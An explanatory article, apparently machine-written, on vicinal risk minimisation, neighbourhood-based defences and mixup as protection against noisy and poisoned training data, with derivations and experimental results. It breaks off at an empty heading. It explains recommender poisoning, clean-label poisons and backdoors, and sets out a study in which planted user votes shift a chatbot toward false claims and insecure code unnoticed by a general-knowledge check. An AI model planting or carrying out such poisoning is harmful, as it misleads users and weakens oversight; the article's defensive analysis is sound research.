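# Vicinal risk minimisation and neighbourhood-focused training against noisy and poisoned interaction data

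## Interaction data, poisoning and how defences are measured

Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM), which dates from around 2000, is a principle for fitting machine learning models to data. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) on the training examples. VRM replaces each example with a small distribution around it and averages the loss over those distributions. A looser family of methods, developed alongside it, trains a model on the real examples closest to the case at hand. Researchers have tried both as protection against bad data, whether accidental or planted deliberately.

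In the literature, "vicinal" can refer to either a vicinity or a neighbourhood. In VRM, a vicinity is the artificial distribution around one training example. A neighbourhood is the set of k real examples or users nearest to the one that needs a prediction. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) uses the word in the second sense. Its method, Real-time Vicinal Defense (RVD), fine-tunes a recommender on each user's nearest neighbours just before making recommendations to that user.

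The case for neighbourhood-focused training is that ordinary training fits a model to everyone's data at once, so a few false records can change its output for people who had nothing to do with them.

### How a recommender learns from a sparse table

A recommender system works from interaction data, which are records of what people did, such as ratings, clicks, purchases or votes. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, distinguish explicit feedback, where users state an opinion, from implicit feedback, where the system infers one from behaviour. Ratings fit in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and nearly all of the table is empty. The MovieLens 1M collection, a standard test set, holds about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, which fill about 4.5% of the cells. In the Yelp data that Xu and colleagues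 use, about 0.15% of the cells are filled.

Matrix factorisation is a way of guessing the missing cells. The system gives each user u a vector p_u and each item i a vector q_i, typically of 20 to 100 numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching entries and adding up:

$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^\top p_u$$

If a user is represented by (1, 0.5) and a film by (3, 2), the predicted rating is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The meanings of these numbers are not set in advance. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, the first dimension ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, but they warn that other dimensions may be impossible to interpret.

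Such vectors are called embeddings. Users with similar histories tend to have similar embeddings, so a program can find the users nearest to a given user. Every method that relies on a neighbourhood depends on the embeddings accurately reflecting which users are similar.

To find the vectors, the system runs through the known ratings again and again. For each one it computes the error, e = r − q·p, and nudges both vectors so as to shrink it:

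$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,p_u - \lambda q_i), \qquad p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,q_i - \lambda p_u)$$

Here γ sets the step size, and λ pulls the numbers towards zero to keep the model from memorising the few ratings it has.

### Why one person's records change another's results

The procedure is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over all n training records:

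$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),\, y_j\big)$$

In a recommender, x_j is a user-item pair, y_j is the recorded rating, ℓ is the loss (such as squared error) and θ contains the vectors of all users and items. The formula gives every record the same weight, whether or not an honest person made it.

It helps to follow a single update. Suppose that a fake user u, an account that an attacker has created, gives item i a rating that exceeds the model's prediction by e. Leaving λ aside, the item's vector moves by γe·p_u. The item has only one vector, which it uses for everybody, so the predicted rating for some other user v moves too, by

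$$\Delta \hat r_{vi} = \gamma\, e\, (p_u^\top p_v)$$

If the step size is 0.1, the error is 4, and a fake user is at (1, 0.5) and a real one at (0.8, 0.6), the dot product of the two users is 1.1. The real user's predicted rating then rises by 0.1 × 4 × 1.1 = 0.44, even though that user has done nothing. The prediction would fall for a user with opposite tastes. A fake account therefore has the most influence over the users it resembles. This is awkward for any neighbourhood defence, because the same account is also a likely candidate for those users' neighbourhoods.

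Averaging over n gives little protection to items with few ratings, even though a single record among a million has only a millionth of the weight. If the users' vectors are held fixed, the best vector for item i depends only on the ratings of item i, so a small number of fake ratings can easily outweigh three honest ones. According to the survey *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), experimenters usually pick unpopular items as targets.

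Huang (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, tested attacks with only one fake user on three datasets of between 1,208 and 2,928 users. Against a weighted form of matrix factorisation, one well-designed account put the target item into the top 50 recommendations of 0.7% of users on home-improvement purchases, 11.8% on music data from Last.fm and 21.3% on car products. Fifty fake accounts raised these shares to 6.2%, 19.2% and 44.1%. The effect varies a great deal with the data. The datasets are also tiny, and one account in 1,208 is equivalent to more than 800 on a service with a million users. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, used an Amazon book dataset. With fake users equal to 0.1% of the user base, their attack got its target into the top 20 for 1.14% of real users, and with 0.05% the figure was 0.38%. The closest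 comparable older attack scored zero in both cases.

### Accidental noise and deliberate poisoning

Most bad records are unintentional. People click by accident or buy presents for relatives with different tastes, and annotators mislabel images. Zhang and colleagues call this natural noise. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wishes. The main practical difference is that accidental errors scatter over many items and partly cancel, while planted records all push the model in the same direction.

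In an experiment in the same survey, random noise lowered recommendation accuracy more than a poisoning attack did. Zhang and colleagues trained SASRec, a recommender that treats each user's history as a sequence, on news-reading data and scored it with NDCG@20, which rewards placing relevant items near the top of a list of 20. The score was 6.50 on the original data and fell to 5.46 with random misclicks at a rate of 10%. Under a "bandwagon" attack, in which fake users pair the target item with popular ones, it was 6.34, a drop well within the variation between runs. The amounts of noise and poisoning are not comparable, so the contrast is rough, but it fits the aim of a seller who wants to promote one product without raising alarm about the rest.

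Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, sort attacks by aim. An untargeted attack degrades recommendations in general, and they suggest that a rival platform would be the typical culprit. A targeted attack promotes or demotes particular items, which is more in the line of an individual vendor. Either way they describe the attacker's task as one optimisation wrapped around another:

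$$\max_{D_M}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(D \cup D_M;\,\theta)$$

In the inner problem, the platform trains as usual on the honest data D and the planted data D_M. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses D_M, anticipating the result of that training. An attacker without access to the real system can solve both problems on a substitute model and hope that the planted records also work on the real system.

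Three types of targeted poisoning matter for the evidence on vicinal and neighbourhood methods.

In a promotion attack, fake users click on a target item or rate it highly, and otherwise behave like ordinary customers. The aim is to get the item recommended to real users.

A clean-label poison is a training example with a correct label and slightly changed content, often changed so that its embedding is close to that of a chosen victim example. Checking the labels doesn't reveal the poison, but the trained model gets the victim wrong.

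A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. In BadNets, which Mao and colleagues treat as the classic example, the attacker adds the trigger to a few training images and changes their labels to that answer.

Xu and colleagues deal only with promotion attacks. Research on clean-label poisons and backdoors has mostly concerned image classifiers, and a defence's success there is not evidence that it works for recommenders.

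### Measuring a defence

The usual measure of a promotion attack is the target hit ratio, HR@K:

$$\text{HR@}K = \frac{\text{eligible real users with the target item in their top } K}{\text{all eligible real users}}$$

For example, if a shop has 1,010 real customers and ten of them already own the target item, 1,000 are eligible. Before the attack, the item is in the top 50 recommendations for two of them, so HR@50 is 0.002. The attack raises the count to 300 and the ratio to 0.30. If a defence then lowers the count to 40, the ratio falls to 0.04, which is a large improvement but still twenty times the ratio before the attack. Both the numerator and the denominator exclude fake accounts. When there are several target items, experimenters average their ratios.

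The choice of K matters when comparing target hit ratios across papers. Mao and colleagues use 20, while Xu and colleagues use 50 on three datasets and 500 on Yelp, although few people scroll through 500 recommendations. The term "hit ratio" is also ambiguous, because many authors use it for the share of ordinary test items that a recommender finds, which should be high, while the target hit ratio should be low.

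Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test cases, the ones the attacker is not trying to change. Xu and colleagues measure it by hiding one item from each user's history and checking whether the recommender suggests it. "Clean" describes only the test cases. The training data may or may not contain poison, so there are two different tests. Accuracy after poisoned training measures how good the service remains during an attack. Training on unpoisoned data instead shows how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. This matters because nobody knows in advance when an attack will come, so the defence has to run all the time.

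A defence can do well on poisoned data and badly on clean data, because the damage it repairs in the first case may hide the harm it does. The survey by Zhang and colleagues contains a likely example, though with accidental noise instead of poison. They added ADT, a method meant to identify and correct noisy records, to SASRec. With misclicks in the training data, the accuracy score was 5.49 with ADT and 5.46 without it, so the method appeared to do no harm. On the original data, ADT lowered the score from 6.50 to 6.00. The runs vary enough that a half-point drop is not conclusive, but a table with only the noisy results would have left it out entirely. The main accuracy table in the RVD paper gives accuracy before and after the defence under each of seven attacks, but has no column for unpoisoned training.

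Reporting only the percentage lost under perturbation is no better, because a method can lose a smaller percentage and still score lower both with and without the perturbation. In the same survey, misclicks reduced plain matrix factorisation's accuracy score by 22%, from 4.57 to 3.55. With R1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, the score fell by 18%, from 4.01 to 3.29.

All these figures also depend on how much the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, if a platform deletes accounts with odd histories, an adaptive attacker gives the fake accounts ordinary histories. Xu and colleagues assume what they call the worst case, an attacker who knows all the data and the model's structure and parameters, but they don't list the defence among the things the attacker knows. Such an attacker could still not plan for a round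 of fine-tuning just before each recommendation.

### Votes on a chatbot's answers

The same weakness can appear wherever a company trains on pooled feedback from the public. Language model providers, for example, collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and periodically update their models with them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one ordinary user, who can only write prompts and vote on the answers, could change the model for everyone else.

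The experiments used simulated feedback logs and open models of about seven billion parameters. In the basic set-up, the model trained on 2,000 feedback records, a tenth of them from the attacker. It chose a false claim about an invented creature in 5% of two-option multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the variant of the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model also preferred an insecure way of writing code in 53% of multiple-choice questions and produced it in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only that score would have missed the attack.

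Honest votes did little to dilute the effect. With 100 planted records, which one patient person could easily produce, among 10,000 ordinary ones, the fake-news rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the absolute number of planted records matters more than their share. They guess that this is because the planted votes all favour the same answer, while the ordinary votes are mostly about something else and so do not counteract them. This is plausible, since pooled training combines the effects of all the votes.

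The effect on open-ended answers is much weaker. When asked about the invented creature and the financial news, the model reverted to its original answers at the smaller volumes of data. Even with 5,000 planted records out of 10,000, only 16% of open-ended answers were poisoned in a preliminary run. The figures above come from KTO, which learns from single up or down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Hillel and colleagues report 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They describe these effects as comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with 51% and 65%. The experiments did not include a live service, and commercial providers may filter votes in ways that outsiders cannot examine.

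## How vicinal risk minimisation replaces points with distributions

Vapnik (2000) introduced VRM in "The Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle and the SVMs", a chapter written for the second edition of his textbook *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*. A footnote there explains the name and the assumption behind it, that most points close to a training example have the same label as the example, or nearly the same. (A label is the answer the model should learn, such as a rating or a diagnosis.) *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, 2000), which Vapnik co-wrote, then gave the principle the form that later researchers have mostly used. The assumption about labels is reasonable for genuine records but fails for false ones, which limits what VRM can do against poisoning.

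### Spreading out the training examples

A model f is useful if its loss is low on the cases it will meet in future. If P is the distribution from which all cases come, the quantity to minimise is the expected risk:

$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x,y)$$

Nobody knows P, so any method of training has to put an estimate in its place. ERM uses a crude one, with probability 1/n on each training example and zero everywhere else:

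$$dP_{\text{emp}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{x_i}(x)\,\delta_{y_i}(y)$$

Here δ is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at a single point. Replacing P with P_emp turns the integral back into the average training loss. However, P_emp assigns zero probability to a patient whose measurements differ from everyone's in the data, even if only in the third decimal place.

Chapelle and colleagues replace the point mass at x_i with a density P_{x_i} that spreads over the area around it, and leave the point mass at y_i alone. The result is the vicinal risk:

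$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x)$$

The usual vicinity is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on x_i. The standard deviation σ sets its width, and when σ = 0 the formula reduces to ERM.

Suppose there is one training example, with x = 2 and y = 3, and two candidate models, f(x) = 2x and f(x) = x. The models predict 4 and 2, so both have a squared error of 1 and ERM ranks them equally. VRM replaces the point with a vicinity, which in a simple case could put half the weight at x = 1.5 and half at x = 2.5, both with the label 3. The squared errors are then 0 and 4 for f(x) = 2x, an average of 2, and 2.25 and 0.25 for f(x) = x, an average of 1.25. VRM therefore selects f(x) = x, because its predictions change less across the vicinity.

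For most models the integral has no simple formula, but a program can approximate it by sampling. Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*, describe using a Gaussian vicinity as equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs while keeping their labels. They treat VRM as the principle behind data augmentation, which means training on slightly altered copies of the data.

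Vapnik's original version averages the model's predictions over the vicinity and then computes the loss of that average, whereas Chapelle and colleagues average the losses. In the example, the steep model's average prediction is still 4 and the shallow model's is still 2, so Vapnik's version ranks them equally. He notes that for linear models with symmetric vicinities, his method gives the same solution as an ordinary support vector machine. It therefore makes a difference only for non-linear models or asymmetric vicinities.

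### Gaussian vicinities and ridge regression

With a linear model and squared loss, the vicinal risk has an exact formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, and write a random point in the vicinity of x_i as x_i + ε. Each coordinate of the noise ε is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². If e_i = y_i − w·x_i − b is the error at the training example itself, the squared error at the random point is

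$$(e_i - w\cdot\varepsilon)^2 = e_i^2 - 2e_i\,(w\cdot\varepsilon) + (w\cdot\varepsilon)^2$$

Next, average over the noise. The first term doesn't involve ε and stays as it is. The middle term vanishes, because the noise is as likely to push the prediction up as down. For the last term, multiply out the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big] = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} w_j w_k\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k] = \sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2 = \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

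The products of different coordinates average to zero, since the coordinates are independent, and each squared coordinate averages to σ². Adding up over the training examples gives

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, a method from 1970 that adds a penalty on large weights to the mean squared error. Under VRM, the penalty's strength is the variance of the cloud around each example. The small example above agrees with the formula. Its two-point vicinity has a variance of 0.25, so the steep model scores 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 and the shallow one 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. The derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the cloud doesn't have to be Gaussian. For non-linear models, Chapelle and colleagues note that a Taylor expansion leads to penalties on the derivatives of f, which again favour predictions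 that change slowly.

### Links to older classifiers

For classification, take labels of +1 and −1 and a straight boundary w·x + b = 0. Fix the length of w at 1, so that w·x_i + b is the signed distance from example i to the boundary. Let the loss be 1 for a point on the wrong side and 0 for a point on the right side. Noise parallel to the boundary makes no difference, and the noise perpendicular to it is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. The vicinal risk is then the average probability that a jittered copy of an example lands on the wrong side:

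$$R_{\text{vic}}(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.5, an example at distance 1 on the correct side contributes 2.3%, and one at distance 0.25 contributes 31%.

ERM's loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, while the vicinal loss rises along an S-shaped curve. Dividing w and b by σ removes σ from the formula but requires the length of w to equal 1/σ. Except for the exact shape of the curve, the result is a constrained version of the logistic classifier, a standard method that passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function. Chapelle and colleagues show more generally that blurring the data with a given kernel (the shape of the cloud) has the same effect as keeping the original data and blurring the loss with that kernel.

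A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training examples. The VRM classifier becomes an SVM in the limit as σ tends to 0, provided that some straight boundary separates the two classes. Chapelle and colleagues take the proof from earlier work on Bayesian classifiers. With σ = 0.5, an example at distance 1 from the boundary contributes about 700 times as much to the risk as an example at distance 2. Halving σ raises the ratio to about 50 billion. As σ shrinks, almost all the risk comes from the examples nearest to the boundary, and the way to lower it is to move the boundary away from them. When σ is exactly 0, however, the method is plain ERM, for which every boundary that separates the classes is equally good.

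At the other extreme, f is unrestricted. The sum of the Gaussian clouds is a Parzen window estimate of the density, and the function that minimises the vicinal risk is the Parzen window classifier. At each point, it chooses the class whose clouds have the greater total height. ERM gives no useful answer here, because an unrestricted function can memorise every label and take any value elsewhere.

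A vicinity can extend further in some directions than in others. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 after a small shift or rotation, so a designer can stretch its vicinity in those directions. Chapelle and colleagues show that Tangent-Prop, an earlier technique for making a model ignore such changes, is a special case of VRM. Choosing a vicinity is harder for a recommender than for digits, because it is much less clear how far a customer's purchase history can change before the same rating becomes implausible.

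### Tests with few training examples

The 2000 paper's practical novelty was giving each example its own width. A wide cloud is the safer estimate where data are sparse, while a narrow one can preserve detail where data are dense. Chapelle and colleagues first tried this on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which they describe as 589 examples with 30 measurements each. They set each example's width to its average distance from the five closest training examples, multiplied by a common factor. The width of a vicinity thus depends on nearby examples, but training still covers all the examples together.

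They compared two versions of VRM with two SVMs. The hard-margin SVM separates the training examples without error, while the soft-margin SVM allows some errors but penalises them. All the classifiers were linear. The table gives the percentage of errors, averaged over 100 runs.

| Classifier | 10 training examples | 20 training examples | 40 training examples | 80 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
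| Hard-margin SVM | 11.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Soft-margin SVM | 11.1 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| VRM, fixed width | 10.8 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| VRM, adaptive widths | 9.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The soft-margin SVM is the fairer comparison, because it also has a setting that can be tuned by cross-validation (trying out settings on held-back data). Adaptive VRM beats it by 1.5 percentage points with 10 training examples and by 0.3 with 80. The fixed-width version is never more than 0.6 points ahead. Chapelle and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

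The second test was to tell handwritten ones from other digits in MNIST, a standard image collection, with 10,000 test images. As a shortcut, Chapelle and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron with an S-shaped output, stopped training early, and imitated adaptive widths by changing the slope of the S for each example. With 250 ones and 250 other digits for training, the error was 3.34% for a hard-margin SVM, 2.79% for VRM with a fixed slope and 2.54% with adaptive slopes. With 1,000 of each, the errors were 2.94%, 2.08% and 1.96%. The advantage of adaptive over fixed slopes thus fell from 0.25 to 0.12 percentage points, while the advantage of fixed-slope VRM over the SVM grew from 0.55 to 0.86. Chapelle and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, but they did not include a soft-margin SVM in this test, so part of VRM's gain may come from tolerating some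 training errors.

A third experiment extended VRM to unlabelled data by using the model's prediction at each unlabelled point as the label for the area around that point. The data came from two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions, centred at −1.6 and 1.6 with a variance of 1. Adding 100 unlabelled points to 20 labelled ones reportedly cut the error from 5.0% to 4.3%. Both figures are below 5.5%, the lowest error any classifier can achieve on these distributions, so either the results or the description must be wrong.

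Chapelle and colleagues call their results preliminary in the abstract. The results support the claim that VRM can help when training examples are scarce. The researchers did not add false records or change any labels, so their tests provide no evidence about poisoning.

### What the generalisation bounds prove

Chapelle and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked a full theoretical understanding of VRM, but they had a rough idea of when it should work. VRM can cope with a very flexible class of models if the vicinal distributions together estimate the real distribution well, but it needs a simple class if the estimate is poor. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) gave this idea a mathematical basis in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*.

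A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than its training figure suggests. In VRM the training figure is the vicinal risk. With probability at least 1 − t, the following holds for every model f in the class at once:

$$R(f) - R_{\text{vic}}(f) \;\le\; 4\,\Omega_v + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\left(\log \mathcal{N} + \log\frac{2}{t}\right)}$$

The loss always lies between a and b. 𝒩 measures the complexity of the model class, roughly by counting how many noticeably different models it contains. Apart from constants, the square-root term is the same as in the classical bounds for ERM, and it shrinks as n grows.

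The new part is Ω_v. It compares a model's true risk with the risk the same model would have if every possible case, not just the training examples, had a cloud around it. Ω_v is the largest value of the first risk minus the second over a representative set of models.

A negative Ω_v makes the bound tighter than the one for ERM. It means that the vicinal distributions exaggerate the models' errors, which offsets how much memorising the training data makes a model's error look smaller than it is. A positive Ω_v is a sign of a badly chosen vicinity, although the bound can still be useful if the class of models is simple.

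In the ridge case, the difference for each model is −σ²‖w‖², which is never positive and falls as σ grows. But a wider cloud also raises the vicinal risk, to which the bound is added, so a more negative difference doesn't by itself make a wider cloud better. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao read a negative Ω_v as meaning that VRM generalises better than ERM, but the theorem only limits the gap between a model's true risk and its vicinal risk. It doesn't compare the accuracy of a model trained by VRM with that of one trained by ERM. In a further theorem, they show that the difference is likely to be negative for the model VRM selects, provided that the clouds closely approximate the true distribution, which is usually unknown.

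To relate 𝒩 to the complexity of the original models, Zhang, Hsieh and Tao also need a demanding assumption. This is a Lipschitz condition, which here limits how fast the average loss over the cloud around a point can change with the loss at that point. It requires two models with equal losses at the point to have equal average losses over the cloud. The steep and shallow lines in the small example both have a loss of 1 at the point, but their averages over the cloud are 2 and 1.25, so the condition can fail even for linear regression with squared loss.

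For poisoned data, the most important assumption is that the training examples are drawn independently from P, the distribution on which the model will be judged. Planted records are not drawn from the distribution of honest behaviour. One could keep the theorem by defining P as the mixture of honest and planted records, but its guarantee would then apply to accuracy on that mixture. Predicting a top rating for the target item would count as correct whenever a fake user had given one.

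### A false record becomes a cloud of false records

In the vicinal risk formula, x varies over the cloud while y_i stays fixed, so if y_i is false, every point in the cloud has the same false label. For example, a fake user's five-star rating is also assigned to many imaginary users with similar tastes.

Matrix factorisation shows how little this does to stop a fake rating. Hold the users' embeddings fixed and put a Gaussian vicinity around the embedding p_u of the user who rated item i. Averaged over the cloud, the update to the item's vector is

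$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\,p_u - \sigma^2 q_i)$$

This is the standard update for the item, with σ² in place of the regularisation constant λ, so a recommender with ordinary regularisation already uses this simple form of VRM. The term e_ui·p_u, through which a fake rating does its damage, is unchanged. In the earlier example with one fake user, this term still adds 0.44 to the real user's predicted rating in one step. The new term subtracts γσ² times the current prediction, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and the current prediction is 1. Honest ratings cause the same shrinkage, so it does not single out the fake.

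The VRM classifier is less affected by mislabelled examples deep inside the other class. Its S-shaped loss curve is almost flat that far on the wrong side of the boundary, so moving the boundary slightly would hardly change the loss on these examples, and they have almost no influence on where it is placed. In a soft-margin SVM, the loss keeps rising in a straight line, so such an example has as much influence as one just over the boundary. But the protection comes mostly from capping the loss at 1, which the original step-shaped loss also did. An attacker who knows about it can place false examples near the boundary, where the curve is steepest.

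Wide clouds can also let correct records outweigh an isolated mistake. Suppose a Parzen window classifier has two correctly labelled positive examples at −1 and 1 on a line, and one example at 0 wrongly labelled negative. Each cloud has a height of 1 at its centre. With σ = 0.5, the two positive clouds have a combined height of only 0.27 at 0, so the classifier gives the wrong answer there. With σ = 1, their combined height is 1.21 and the answer is right. If a second mislabelled example is added at 0, the height of the negative clouds there becomes 2, which the positive clouds can never reach, however wide they are. This smoothing therefore suits scattered accidental errors much better than planted records, which an attacker can put in the same place. Wide clouds also blur real differences between groups of users.

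Adaptive widths could make the problem worse. Under the rule from the breast-cancer test, each of six nearly identical fake accounts would have the other five as its closest examples. Their clouds would therefore be very narrow and very tall, and would dominate predictions for any real user at that spot.

Clean-label poisons pose a related problem because the attacker has often placed the poison's embedding right beside the victim's. A vicinity drawn around the poison in embedding space would then include the victim and give it the poison's label, whereas noise added to the raw image might spoil the attacker's changes, so the choice of space matters. The general definition that Zhang, Hsieh and Tao use also lets the vicinity extend over labels, as in mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and their labels.

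## Mixing training examples to resist wrong labels and poisons

Unlike a Gaussian vicinity, mixup changes the label along with the input. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed taking two training examples at random and training on a blend of them:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

In classification, the label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The program draws a new λ for each pair from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A large α keeps λ near one half. As α approaches 0, nearly every draw is close to 0 or 1, and the method reduces to ERM.

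Mixup is a form of VRM in which the vicinity of an example consists of the straight lines joining it to all the other training examples. Points in this vicinity can be far from the example. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* that SMOTE, an older technique for datasets with rare classes, interpolates only between examples of a rare class and their nearest neighbours. Zhang and colleagues did not get mixup's gains when they blended only examples with the same label, so the benefit seems to depend on blending examples from different classes.

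### How blending weakens a false label

The Parzen window example had two correctly labelled positives (label 1) at x = −1 and x = 1, and a positive at x = 0 mislabelled as negative (label 0). If mixup pairs the example at x = 1 with the mislabelled one and draws λ = 0.7, the blend is at x = 0.7 and has the label 0.7. The correct label there is 1, so the mislabelled example has introduced an error of 0.3. If Gaussian noise had moved the mislabelled example to the same point, its label would still have been 0, an error of 1.

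With α = 1, a third of the blends at distance d from the false example (with d between 0 and 1) come from pairing −1 with 1 and have the label 1. The other two thirds involve the false example and have the label d, so the average label is (1 + 2d)/3. This average is about 1/3 next to the false example and passes 1/2 at d = 0.25. A flexible model trained on these blends would still give the wrong answer between −0.25 and 0.25, but less confidently.

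Mixing moves part of the error from the false example to its partners but does not remove any of it. The average label in the example should be 1, but it is 2/3 both before and after mixing. Mixing does change how hard the error is to memorise. Under ERM, a network can store a single mislabelled image as an exception. Under mixup, it would have to reproduce the false label, in the right proportion, in blends with every other image, and 50,000 images make 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues expected this to be much harder for networks than learning blends of correctly labelled images.

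That argument shows only that mixup makes false labels harder to fit, and a large enough network might still fit them. In the example, the blends of −1 and 1 pass over the false point and pull its label up, but real images seldom line up this way. The blends closest to a mislabelled image are mostly that image with a faint trace of another, and they have nearly its full false label. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models and under mild conditions, mixup training also minimises the ordinary empirical risk, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the false labels too. Simple models are less flexible, and *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with two input values and a one-weight logistic classifier, where the best mixup solution differs from the ERM solution.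 For large networks, though, much of the protection probably comes from stopping training before it reaches its optimum.

### Experiments with random label errors

The original tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the training labels at random and trained an 18-layer network for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They compared mixup with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The table gives the error rate, as a percentage, on correctly labelled test images at the end of training.

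| Labels replaced | ERM | Dropout | Mixup | Mixup and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.6 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 44.6 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 80% | 73.9 | 35.1 | 30.9 | 24.8 |

With 20% of the labels replaced, the ERM network eventually reproduced more than 99% of the random labels. The mixup network's predictions differed from 86% of them, close to the 90% expected from a model unaffected by random labels in ten classes. On the original data, mixup with α = 1 cut the same network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%.

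These were strong results in 2017, but they depended on the choice of α. The mixup figures in the table come from α = 8 or α = 32, chosen from four values. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection whose labels were not corrupted, values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, and large values kept the network from fitting the data properly. This makes it hard to choose between small and large values without knowing how many labels are wrong. Even small values of α raised the test error of a small network for recognising spoken commands, from 10.3% to as much as 11.3%.

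Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, that training with mixup for too long can reduce test accuracy. They trained a similar network on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, with the standard labels and no other augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, which did not happen with ERM.

The explanation is that blending creates wrong labels of its own. Suppose that the true rule is y = x². Examples at 0 and 2 have the labels 0 and 4, so an equal blend is at x = 1 with the label 2, when the right answer is 1. In the same way, a blend of two images can look like something from a third class. Liu and colleagues analysed the effect in a regression model trained by small steps. With a single parameter θ, their solution after training time t is

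$$\theta_t - \theta^* = (\theta_0-\theta^*)\,e^{-ct} + (1-e^{-ct})\,\theta_{\text{noise}}$$

Here θ* is the solution for correctly labelled blends, θ_noise is the shift due to the wrong labels, and c sets the learning speed. The first term shrinks as the model learns the real pattern. The second starts at zero and grows until the model has fully learned the error. If training stops at the right time, the model learns most of the real pattern and little of the error. The analysis covers regression, and Liu and colleagues offer it only as a guide to what happens in classification.

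Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SelectMix*, report an extreme case, using flipped labels on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With half the labels wrong, plain mixup reached 99.5% accuracy at its best epoch but averaged only 71.2% over the last ten. The same network without mixup finished at 99.3%. Only someone with a set of correctly labelled test images could have known when to stop. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, mixup stayed ahead to the end, with 69.5% against 64.9%. (The paper's introduction gives mixup a loss of 12 percentage points at this noise level, which its own results contradict.)

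SelectMix chooses mixing partners instead of drawing them at random. It first splits the training data into parts and predicts each part's labels with a model trained on the others. If the prediction disagrees with the given label, it treats the example as suspect and blends it with a trusted one, using a label that is part given and part predicted. All other examples stay as they are. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, SelectMix's final accuracy was 91.0%. But most of the gain over plain mixup comes from the predictions. When Liu and colleagues replaced every label with its prediction and then mixed at random, the result was 89.9%. With 80% of the labels flipped, the predictions were poor, and SelectMix's best epoch reached 44.4%, compared with 56.9% for plain mixup.

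SelectMix would probably defend poorly against clean-label poisons. A model's predictions would usually agree with the poisons' labels, so the poisons would go into training unmixed.

### Mixup against a clean-label attack

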